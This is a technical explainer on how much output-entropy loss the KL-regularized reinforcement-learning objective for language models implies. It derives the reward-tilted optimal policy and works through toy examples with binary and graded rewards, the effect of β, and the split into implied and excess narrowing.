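# How much loss of entropy the KL-regularized reward objective itself implies

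## What policy does KL-regularized training aim at, and why would it be less varied?

A language model assigns a probability to every output, or string of text, that could follow a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called its reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, π, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with output y.

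Models often give less varied answers after this stage than before it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) sums up the evidence as higher quality but less diversity. Part of this loss may come from the training objective itself, though it is usually read as a sign that something went wrong. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes a training algorithm, treats "entropy collapse" as a major challenge for reinforcement learning and discusses ways to prevent it. (Entropy, defined below, is the standard measure of variety.) The common objective penalizes moving away from the starting model, and with that penalty it has a single best policy, which has a known formula. If that policy is less varied than the starting model, even a perfect optimizer would produce part of the loss.

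### The rewards and the penalty

The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network learns it from people's choices. For language models, this method goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict those picks by scoring continuations, and the language model was then trained using the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did the same with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. This kind of reward is graded, meaning that it is a real number and two different outputs will rarely get exactly the same one.

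In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR under that name as the final training stage for a family of open models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact answer matching for mathematics as typical checks. The reward is usually pass or fail, as in *ReSyn* (2026), where a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

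Either kind of reward can go into the same objective:

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E[r] is the average reward of π's outputs, and the reference policy π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it grows as π puts probability on outputs that are rare under π_ref. The weight of the penalty is β > 0. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is still valid, and partly as an "entropy bonus". Stiennon and colleagues add that it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. Some RLVR work drops the penalty, which amounts to setting β = 0.

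### Five outputs

Suppose a prompt has only five possible outputs, A to E, and a verifier accepts A, B and C. The reference probabilities below come from a toy example in Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The rest of the table is arithmetic, and the last column is explained shortly.

| Output | Probability under π_ref | Surprisal (nats) | Reward | Probability under the best policy, β = 0.5 |
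|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.176 |
| B | 0.22 | 1.51 | 1 | 0.388 |
| C | 0.18 | 1.71 | 1 | 0.317 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.060 |
| E | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.060 |

The surprisal of an output y is −log π_ref(y), so rare outputs have high surprisal. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The entropy H(π) of a policy is the average of −log π(y) over that policy's own outputs. For the reference policy this is 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.22 × 1.51 + 0.18 × 1.71 + 0.50 × 1.39, or about 1.565 nats. Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number of outputs, exp(H), the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. The reference policy's effective number is 4.78, compared with 5 for five equally likely outputs and 1 for a policy that always produces the same output, whose entropy is 0.

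These are entropies over whole outputs. Training papers such as *CE-GPPO* often report entropy per token instead (the word-piece a model generates at each step), and the two measures are not interchangeable.

With these definitions the phrase "entropy bonus" turns out to be half right. Writing log(π/π_ref) as log π − log π_ref and averaging over π's outputs gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = (average surprisal of π's outputs) − H(π)

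so the objective is the average reward, plus β times the entropy, minus β times the average surprisal. The penalty does pay for variety. It also charges for outputs that the reference policy makes rare, and a policy can lower that charge by staying with common outputs. Only if the reference policy spread its probability evenly over all outputs would the surprisal term be a constant and the penalty a pure entropy bonus.

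### With no penalty

When β = 0, the objective is just the average reward. In the example, a policy that always answers A has entropy 0 and gets an average reward of 1, the maximum. Any mixture of A, B and C also gets 1, so maximizing reward alone allows a single-output policy but doesn't require one. If the reward is graded and one output scores highest, the optimal policy must always give that output, because putting any probability on another would lower the average.

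Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They distinguish it from poor exploration and a badly specified reward. Even if training sampled all possible outputs evenly and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still put all its probability on the top-scoring output. They concede in a footnote that someone who wants a translation may care only about the single best one, but they argue that a full distribution also captures the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often of poor quality.

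The penalty changes the ranking and, at β = 0.5, puts the always-A policy below the untrained reference policy. The always-A policy has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the reference, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15. The reference policy passes half the time and incurs no penalty, so it scores 0.5.

### The best policy

The policy that maximizes J is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Call it the target and write it π*:

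π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Z just makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which Dymetman gives in this form, takes a few lines. From the definition, log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substitute this into the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the target:

KL(π‖π*) = E[log π − log π_ref] − E[r]/β + log Z = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z

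Multiply by β and rearrange, and the original objective appears:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and its score is β·log Z. The argument requires β > 0 and a finite Z, and Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian to zero, and describes the result as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

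In the example with β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for the accepted outputs and 1 for the rejected ones. This makes Z = 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 ≈ 4.19, and dividing by Z gives the last column of the table. The pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.881, the entropy falls from 1.565 to 1.374 nats, and the effective number of outputs falls from 4.78 to 3.95. Training that optimized the objective perfectly would therefore reduce entropy by 0.19 nats on this prompt.

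The KL divergence of the target from the reference is 0.33 nats, which is different from the amount of entropy lost. A target can even diverge from the reference and gain entropy. If the verifier accepted only A, the rarest output, and β were 1, the target would raise A's probability from 0.10 to 0.23 and shrink the others in proportion. Its entropy would be 1.600 nats, slightly above the reference's, because making a rare output more likely can even out the probabilities.

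The target above is for one prompt. The full objective averages over a set of prompts, but the formula lets the policy's behavior on one prompt change without affecting any other, so the best policy can be found separately for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore writes the normalizer as Z(x), with one value for each prompt. The paper also proves that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves its target unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. So if every output earns the same reward, as on a problem the model can never solve, the target is the reference policy and the objective implies no loss of entropy. A real network cannot treat prompts separately because it uses the same weights for all of them, which is one reason a trained policy might miss its target.

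### Training as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. To make the evidence a proper probability, they introduce a binary variable O that equals 1 with a probability depending on the output's reward. This requires rewards of at most zero, which is easy to ensure by subtracting a constant.

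In the running example, subtracting 1 from every reward gives accepted outputs a reward of 0 and rejected ones −1. At β = 0.5, an accepted output then gives O = 1 with certainty, and a rejected one gives O = 1 with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output was accepted, given O = 1, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.881, the same as the target's pass rate. Because maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), the training is variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a posterior that is hard to sample from directly.

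According to Korbak and colleagues, this explains why the penalty works. It turns a search for the single best output into an update of a whole distribution, which preserves much of the original model's fluency and diversity. The same reading also gives a reason to expect some loss of entropy, since a standard result in information theory is that learning the value of a variable cannot raise entropy *on average*. But that average covers both values of O, and training conditions only on O = 1, which is why entropy can rise in the case where only A passes.

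The analogy is weakest in its treatment of β, which sets the strength of the evidence. In ordinary inference that strength comes from how the data arose, but here a developer picks it. A small β amounts to treating the reward as overwhelming evidence. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers limited guidance on such choices. It therefore doesn't establish how much diversity the target *should* keep, only that the amount is determined once β is fixed. A theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), finds that output diversity keeps declining without a KL term and that the model retains some diversity with one. How much it retains depends on the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings it is very little, and that collapse is built into the objective, a claim that others dispute.

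### Two parts of a fall in entropy

Suppose training has produced a policy π whose entropy is lower than the reference policy's. Adding and subtracting the target's entropy splits the fall in two:

H(π_ref) − H(π) = [H(π_ref) − H(π*)] + [H(π*) − H(π)]

The first bracket is the *implied narrowing*, the entropy lost in the target. The second is the *excess narrowing*, any further entropy the trained policy has lost. Either can be negative. For example, a run that stops early may leave the policy with more entropy than its target, which makes the excess negative.

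Dymetman's toy example includes a policy that can stand in for a trained one. It gives A and B probability 0.05 each, C 0.88, and D and E 0.01 each. Its pass rate is 98%, so it would look successful judged by accuracy alone. Its entropy is 0.504 nats, an effective number of 1.66 outputs, which is 1.061 nats below the reference. If β was 0.5, the target accounts for 0.192 nats of that fall and the remaining 0.869 is excess. The policy has also moved too far under the objective itself, since it scores 0.37 and the untrained reference scores 0.5.

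Now suppose β was 0.05. The target then almost always passes and has an entropy of 1.051 nats. The implied narrowing is 0.514 nats and the excess is 0.547 nats, so the target accounts for nearly half of the fall in entropy instead of under a fifth. The reference policy, the trained policy, the rewards and the measured drop in entropy are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires computing H(π*) as well as measuring entropy before and after training.

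## How does the target's entropy depend on β?

The target entropies in the five-output example came from listing every output, which is impossible for a language model. But for any reward, a few averages determine the target's entropy and show whether a stronger reward will lower or raise it.

The parameter λ = 1/β is easier to work with than β. It sets how strongly the reward reweights the reference policy. At λ = 0 the target is the reference policy, and the reward's influence increases with λ.

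### Three quantities from one function

Let A(λ) = log Z, the logarithm of the normalizer in the formula for π*. Its derivative is

A′(λ) = Σ_y π_ref(y)·r(y)·exp(λr(y)) / Z = E_π*[r]

so the slope of A is the target's mean reward. Call this m. To see how the target itself changes, take the logarithm of its formula, log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + λr(y) − A(λ), and differentiate:

dπ*(y)/dλ = π*(y)·(r(y) − m)

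An output gains probability when its reward is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Now take any quantity f that has a value for each output, such as its length. Multiplying by f(y) and summing over outputs gives

d/dλ E_π*[f] = E_π*[f·(r − m)] = Cov_π*(f, r)

The covariance is positive when f and the reward tend to be high together. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) lists this rule among the standard facts about exponential reweighting. Setting f = r gives A″(λ) = Var(r), the variance of the reward under the target. Variance cannot be negative, so a smaller β never lowers the target's mean reward.

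The KL divergence also follows from A. Since log(π*/π_ref) = λr − A, averaging over the target's outputs gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) = λA′(λ) − A(λ)

and its derivative is A′ + λA″ − A′ = λ·Var(r). The divergence therefore grows with λ as long as the target still produces outputs with different rewards.

### The entropy identity

Applied to the target, the earlier formula for the KL divergence (average surprisal minus entropy) rearranges to

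H(π*) = E_π*[surprisal] − KL(π*‖π_ref)

For the reference policy the divergence is zero, so its entropy is just its own mean surprisal. Subtracting one from the other gives the implied narrowing:

H(π_ref) − H(π*) = KL(π*‖π_ref) − (rise in mean surprisal)

The rise is the target's mean surprisal minus the reference policy's, and it is negative if the target favors more common outputs. The table shows the identity applied to the five-output example.

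| β | Mean reward | KL from π_ref | Rise in mean surprisal | Implied narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.014 | 0.030 | −0.016 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.179 | 0.514 |

The KL divergence, which people who train models usually log, equals the loss of entropy only when the mean surprisal stays the same. In this example it overstates the loss at every β, because the accepted outputs are on average rarer than the rejected ones (1.74 against 1.39 nats of surprisal). At β = 3 the target has slightly more entropy than the reference policy, even though the KL divergence is positive.

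The KL divergence can also understate the loss of entropy. Suppose the reference policy π_ref gives probability 0.9 to one correct output and 0.001 to each of 100 wrong ones. As β goes to 0, the target's probability concentrates on the correct output, and its entropy falls from 0.786 nats to 0. Dymetman shows that in this limit the divergence approaches −log of the probability that π_ref gives to the top-scoring outputs. Here that is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, so the entropy loss is more than seven times the divergence. The other 0.680 nats are a fall in mean surprisal under π_ref, because the target no longer gives any probability to the 100 rare outputs.

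### How fast entropy changes

Differentiating the identity gives the effect of a small increase in λ. The surprisal is −log π_ref, so by the covariance rule its average changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π_ref). The divergence changes at the rate λ·Var(r). Together,

dH(π*)/dλ = −λ·Var(r) − Cov(r, log π_ref)

with both the variance and the covariance taken under π*. The variance term can only lower entropy. The covariance term lowers it if high-reward outputs tend to be common under the reference policy, and raises it if they tend to be rare.

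When β is large, λ and the variance term are both close to 0. Starting from the reference policy, the change in mean surprisal is roughly λ times a covariance, while the divergence is only about λ²·Var(r)/2. *BRAT* (2026), a paper on training language models over repeated passes, gives matching expansions for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the mean reward changes in proportion to λ and the KL divergence from π_ref to the target changes in proportion to λ². The two directions of the divergence agree at this order.

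Under a heavy penalty, the sign of the covariance between reward and log π_ref determines whether entropy falls or rises. In the five-output example, this covariance is −0.089 under the reference policy, so entropy at first rises by about 0.089 nats per unit of λ. At β = 10 (λ = 0.1), the mean surprisal is up by 0.009 nats and the divergence is 0.001. The variance term fully offsets the covariance term at β ≈ 2.8, where entropy peaks at 1.581 nats. As β decreases further, entropy falls, dropping below the reference policy's 1.565 nats before β reaches 1.

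The formula has a shorter form. Since log π* = log π_ref + λr − A, and the constant A has no effect on a covariance, the two terms combine into

dH(π*)/dλ = −Cov(r, log π*)

Entropy falls exactly when the better outputs are already the more probable ones under the current target. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an approximation of the same form for a single training step, with the current policy in place of the target. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), Huang, Yan and colleagues point out that a step raises entropy if it happens to reinforce improbable samples, though they expect sampling noise to lower entropy over many steps. That decline would be excess narrowing, since the target contains no sampling noise.

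The sign can also be understood by considering a sharper reference policy, made by raising each output's probability to a power α and renormalizing. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the average reward then changes with α at the rate Cov(r, log π), taken under the sharpened policy. At α = 1, this rate is the negative of the rate at which the target's entropy first changes as λ increases from zero. A weak reward therefore narrows the target if slight sharpening would raise the average reward, and widens it if slight sharpening would lower that average. In the five-output example, sharpening lowers the average reward because the two most common outputs are both wrong.

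The covariance can be positive or negative in a real model. If the model is usually right when it is confident, the covariance is positive, which favors narrowing. Length also matters, because the surprisal of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A reward that favors longer answers will therefore tend to favor high-surprisal ones, and the target may gain sequence entropy for that reason alone.

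If π_ref is uniform, the covariance is zero at every λ and the derivative reduces to −λ·Var(r), so stronger reward can only reduce entropy. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (2026) derives this result for sampling at a chosen temperature, where a token's log probability replaces the reward and there is no reference policy. In control theory, *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* (2020) finds a similar split in how entropy changes along a path between two policies. It includes a covariance with the log of the starting policy, which is zero when that policy is uniform.

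### A target far more varied than its reference

The gain in the five-output example is tiny, but it can be large. Reverse the earlier case, so that the reference policy gives probability 0.9 to one *wrong* output and 0.001 to each of 100 correct ones. Its entropy is

−0.9·log 0.9 − 0.1·log 0.001 = 0.095 + 0.691 = 0.786 nats

or 2.2 effective outputs. Under this policy the reward's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A correct output has 6.80 nats more surprisal than the wrong one (6.91 against 0.11), so the covariance of reward with log π_ref is −0.09 × 6.80 = −0.61. Entropy rises steeply as the reward begins to count:

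| β | Pass rate | Entropy (nats) | Effective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (β → ∞) | 0.100 | 0.786 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 1.610 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 2.765 | 15.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.943 | 4.561 | 95.7 |
| 0.147 | 0.990 | 4.615 | 101 |
| β → 0 | 1.000 | 4.605 | 100 |

The entropy identity gives the limit as β goes to 0. The mean surprisal rises by 6.122 nats and the divergence reaches −log 0.1 = 2.303 nats, so the implied narrowing is 2.303 − 6.122 = −3.820 nats. Training that solved the objective perfectly would turn a model that nearly always makes the same mistake into one that chooses evenly among 100 correct answers.

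Entropy peaks just before the limit, when the wrong output and each of the correct ones are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for the relative probability of two outputs under the target, which predicts where this happens:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The normalizer cancels in the ratio of two outputs' target probabilities, so the ratio depends only on β, the difference in reward and the difference in log-probability under the reference model. With a reward difference of 1 and a log-probability difference of log 900 = 6.80, the wrong output is as likely as each correct one at β = 1/6.80 = 0.147. Below that value, the wrong output is rarer than each correct one, and removing it lowers the entropy slightly.

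This last descent is general when there are finitely many outputs and some score below the maximum. For small β the target rarely produces anything below the top reward, and both the variance and the covariance shrink roughly like exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards. The formula multiplies the variance by λ, so the variance term eventually wins. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, give the approach to the limit as

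H ≈ H₀ + (c/β)·exp(−Δ/β)

where H₀ is the entropy of π_ref restricted to the top-scoring choices. The constant c also sets how far the mean reward falls short of its maximum, which is about c·exp(−Δ/β). In the five-output example c and Δ are both 1 and H₀ is 1.051. At β = 0.2 the approximation gives 1.085 nats and the exact value is 1.089.

They compared these curves with measurements from Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, which they trained to choose the next step in two small planning tasks with 8 and 12 states. They measured entropy over the next state, not over the text. Average reward rose on both tasks, and entropy fell in the later rounds of training. For one representative state, they took H₀, Δ and the maximum reward from the task and fitted only c. The measurements at small β agreed with the resulting curve. However, they had calibrated the scale of β from the same training runs,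 at 3.04 and 3.45 times its nominal value, so the agreement is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the absolute amount of entropy at a given nominal β.

### Closest to the reference, which is different from most varied

The target can lose a lot of entropy. Another policy usually earns the same reward and stays more varied, but it is further from the reference policy.

Take any policy π with the same mean reward m as the target. Expanding KL(π‖π*) with the formula for the target gives KL(π‖π_ref) − λm + A. The last two terms together are −KL(π*‖π_ref), so

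KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_ref)

This is called the Pythagorean identity for KL divergence, by analogy with the squared sides of a right triangle. Since KL(π‖π*) is positive for every π other than the target, the target is the unique closest policy to π_ref among those with mean reward m. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives both results using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) instead proves uniqueness from the convexity of the divergence.

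In the five-output example at β = 0.5, a policy could match the target's pass rate by giving A, B and C probability 0.294 each and D and E 0.060 each. This policy has higher entropy than the target, at 1.416 nats compared with 1.374. But it also diverges more from the reference policy, at 0.374 compared with 0.328, because it gives A and B equal probability when the reference makes B more than twice as likely as A. The difference of 0.046 equals the policy's divergence from the target.

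The policy with the greatest entropy for a given mean reward is proportional to exp(λ′r) for some λ′, with no reference factor. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the same form for an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward and has no KL penalty. This policy coincides with the target if π_ref is uniform, since the KL divergence is then the log of the number of outputs minus the entropy, as Dymetman notes. It also coincides with the target if log π_ref is a linear function of the reward, as in the example with 100 correct answers. Neither condition is likely to hold for language, and maximum entropy would hardly be desirable there anyway, because without the reference factor a fluent answer and a garbled one would be equally likely whenever the reward model gave them the same score.

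The identity is also useful when β is unknown, because it implies that, of all the targets obtained by varying β, the closest to a given policy is the one with the same mean reward. The collapsed policy from the five-output example, which puts 0.88 on C, has a divergence of 1.223 from the reference. The target with the same 98% pass rate has β ≈ 0.26, a divergence of 0.595, and an entropy of 1.142 nats, compared with 0.504 for the collapsed policy. So whatever value of β produced it, the collapsed policy could have reached its pass rate without most of its loss of variety.

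### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make a stronger claim for the penalty in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in both models' objectives. They argue that because the exponential in the formula for π* is never zero, the target has full support (gives every output some probability) whenever π_ref does. They conclude that the error-inserting model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution."

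The conclusion is literally true, since a policy that gives every output some probability is not deterministic. But the entropy of such a policy can still be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if one of a million possible outputs has probability 0.999999 and the others share the remaining probability equally, the entropy is about 0.00003 nats, and it falls further as the shared probability shrinks.

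The coefficients people use in training are small enough for this to matter in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues take two outputs that are equally likely under π_ref and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the target makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. Juneja and colleagues set the coefficients of both their KL penalty and their entropy bonus to 0.01. With both terms, the best policy is proportional to the square root of π_ref times exp(r/0.02), so an advantage of one point in expected reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. They note that the policy concentrates near the best-scoring actions as the coefficient goes to 0.

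Full support also does not distinguish training with a penalty from training without one, because a language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, whose outputs are always positive. Even a model that gives the same answer every time has full support. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π*), is a more informative measure. It grows when the target makes the reference policy's usual outputs very rare. A lower bound in *BRAT* implies that, unless all outputs earn the same reward, this divergence grows at least in proportion to 1/β as β shrinks.

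The penalty does set a lower limit on entropy, but through β. Let m₀ be the reference policy's mean reward and r_max the highest possible one. Since the exponential function is convex, Z is at least exp(m₀/β), so the target can multiply no output's probability by more than exp((r_max − m₀)/β). A policy's entropy is at least the negative log of its largest probability, and therefore

H(π*) ≥ (surprisal of π_ref's most likely output) − (r_max − m₀)/β

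For the five-output example at β = 0.5, this guarantees an entropy of at least 0.386 nats, and the true value is 1.374 nats. At β = 0.001 with a pass rate of one half, the subtracted term is 500 nats, so the lower bound is positive only if even the most likely output has a surprisal above 500 nats. This fits the more cautious description in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the KL term "merely opposes" the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

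As β approaches zero, the target's entropy approaches a limit that depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward and how evenly the reference policy spreads its probability over them. The limit is 1.051 nats for the three accepted outputs in the running example and 4.605 nats for the 100 correct answers. It is zero for a graded reward with a single best output, although the target has full support at every β above zero.

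## How much narrowing does a pass-or-fail reward imply?

With a pass-or-fail reward, the target's entropy at a given β depends on only three properties of the reference policy: how often its outputs pass, how varied the accepted outputs are, and how varied the rejected ones are. In the formula for the entropy loss, most of the loss usually comes from the difference in variety between accepted and rejected outputs.

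### The filtered distribution

Without a penalty, all policies that produce only accepted outputs tie for the highest score, so which of them training reaches depends on the algorithm. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small version of the problem, with several actions that earn 1, one action that earns 0, and a softmax policy over them. It covers REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and a simplified form of GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. With small enough steps, both algorithms end up on a single good action with probability 1. A good action that happens to be sampled early is reinforced, which makes it more likely to be sampled and reinforced again, even though all the good actions earn the same reward.

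A KL penalty breaks the tie. Let p be the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt. The *filtered distribution* is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance, so it gives each accepted output probability π_ref(y)/p and each rejected output zero. For any policy q that produces only accepted outputs, replacing π_ref by p times the filtered distribution gives

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered) − log p

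The first term on the right is zero only if q is the filtered distribution. This is Dymetman's proof that the filtered distribution is the closest always-passing policy to π_ref, at a divergence of −log p. Drawing outputs from the reference policy until one passes gives a sample from the filtered distribution, and takes 1/p attempts on average.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the target tends to the filtered distribution as β goes to 0. They also propose the filtered distribution as the ideal result of training on verifiable problems, because it contains only correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities from the original model. In the five-output example, the filtered distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

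At small β, however, the penalty only weakly separates policies that always pass, because their objectives differ only by β times the difference in their KL divergences. The policy that always answers A has a divergence of 2.30 and the filtered distribution has 0.69, so at β = 0.001 the filtered distribution scores higher by 0.0016. A gain of 0.2 percentage points in pass rate would outweigh the extra penalty for collapsing completely onto one answer.

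Dymetman makes a similar comparison between two imperfect policies. One is a mixture of 93% the filtered distribution and 7% rejected outputs. The other is the collapsed policy from earlier, which puts 0.88 on C and passes 98% of the time. The mixture has a divergence of 0.441 from the reference, and the collapsed policy has 1.223. The two score equally when β times the difference in divergence equals the difference in pass rate, which gives β = 0.05/0.782, or about 0.064. Below that value the collapsed policy scores higher, even though the mixture is much closer to the filtered distribution.

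None of this changes the target, but the weak tie-breaking matters when a model cannot represent the target or the optimizer cannot find it, as in Dymetman's experiment with a tiny bigram model. The filtered distribution can't replace the target in the training objective, because a softmax model always gives rejected outputs some probability, which makes KL(π‖filtered) infinite.

### Pass rate and KL cost at a given β

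The target multiplies the weight of every accepted output by e^λ, where λ = 1/β, and leaves the weight of every rejected output alone. The accepted outputs together had weight p and now have p·e^λ. Dividing by the new total gives the target's pass rate, μ:

μ = p·e^λ / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. Training multiplies the odds by e^λ, so the log-odds rise by exactly 1/β:

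log[μ/(1 − μ)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + 1/β

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same shift as a special case of a more general formula. If the reward takes two values other than 0 and 1, only the gap between them matters, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the target unchanged. A verifier that returns +1 and −1 therefore has twice the effect of one that returns 1 and 0 at the same β.

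The same β can produce very different pass rates on different prompts. Dymetman calculates the β at which the target passes 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the reference policy already passes 90% of the time, no reward is needed and β is infinite. He suggests that developers choose a pass rate and calculate β from it, because comparing two models at the same β mixes the effect of the target pass rate with the strength of the starting model. This requires an estimate of p, the reference policy's pass rate, which developers can get by sampling from that policy.

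The KL divergence follows from the same two weights. Every accepted output's probability changes by the factor μ/p and every rejected output's by (1 − μ)/(1 − p). The divergence is the average log of these factors under the target:

KL(π*‖π_ref) = μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log[(1 − μ)/(1 − p)]

The KL divergence from the reference model increases as the pass rate μ rises from its initial value p towards 1, and it never exceeds −log p, its value for the filtered distribution. This limit is 0.105 nats for a prompt with an initial pass rate of 90%, 0.693 for 50%, and 4.605 for 1%.

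The ceiling lets us check a trained policy without knowing β. If the policy's KL divergence on a prompt is above −log p, it has moved further from the reference than any target could. The collapsed policy fails this check, with a divergence of 1.223 against a ceiling of 0.693. The check is only useful on prompts that the reference policy solves reasonably often, because the ceiling is very high when p is tiny.

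At the values of β that developers often use, the target is almost indistinguishable from the filtered distribution. The target multiplies the odds of passing by about 485 million at β = 0.05, and by a number with 435 digits at β = 0.001. At β = 0.05, a prompt that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts would have a target pass rate of 99.8%.

In such extreme cases, the objective's optimal policy is a poor guide to what training will produce. If a model succeeds on a prompt once in a million attempts, a few dozen samples will almost certainly include no success, so training has nothing to reinforce. An algorithm that learns from samples can approach the optimal policy only on prompts where it sometimes succeeds.

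### The entropy formula

Let H₁ be the entropy of the filtered distribution, and H₀ the entropy of the reference policy conditioned on rejection. These measure how varied the accepted and rejected outputs are. Neither depends on β, because the target multiplies the probabilities of all accepted outputs by one factor and those of all rejected outputs by another.

An accepted output has a probability under the target of μ times its probability under the filtered distribution, so its minus log probability is −log μ plus a term whose average over accepted outputs is H₁. In the same way, the average for rejected outputs is −log(1 − μ) + H₀. Weighting the two averages by μ and 1 − μ gives

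H(π*) = h(μ) + μ·H₁ + (1 − μ)·H₀

where h(μ) = −μ·log μ − (1 − μ)·log(1 − μ) is the entropy of a two-way choice. It measures the uncertainty about whether an output will pass, and it reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693 nats, at μ = 0.5.

In the five-output example, p is 0.5. The entropy is H₁ = 1.051 nats among the three accepted outputs and H₀ = log 2 = 0.693 nats among the two rejected ones, which are equally likely. The table shows how the three terms change with λ.

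| λ | β | Pass rate μ | h(μ) | μ·H₁ | (1 − μ)·H₀ | H(π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.525 | 0.347 | 1.565 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.768 | 0.186 | 1.537 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.926 | 0.083 | 1.374 |
| → ∞ | → 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.051 | 0 | 1.051 |

The entropy falls by 0.514 nats between the first row and the last. Eliminating the uncertainty about whether an output passes removes 0.693 nats. But the accepted outputs are more varied than the rejected ones, so moving the rejected half of the probability onto them adds back 0.179 nats.

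Setting μ = p in the formula gives the entropy of the reference policy. Subtracting the target's entropy leaves the implied narrowing:

H(π_ref) − H(π*) = h(p) − h(μ) + (μ − p)·(H₀ − H₁)

As β goes to 0, μ goes to 1 and this becomes

h(p) + (1 − p)·(H₀ − H₁)

If right and wrong outputs are equally varied, only h(p) remains, so the implied narrowing is at most 0.693 nats. This maximum occurs at a pass rate of one half and halves the effective number of outputs. For prompts whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, h(p) averages 0.5 nats. Over a 500-token answer, even 0.693 nats is a loss of 0.0014 nats per token, too small to notice on a typical training plot. A large implied narrowing must therefore come from the other term.

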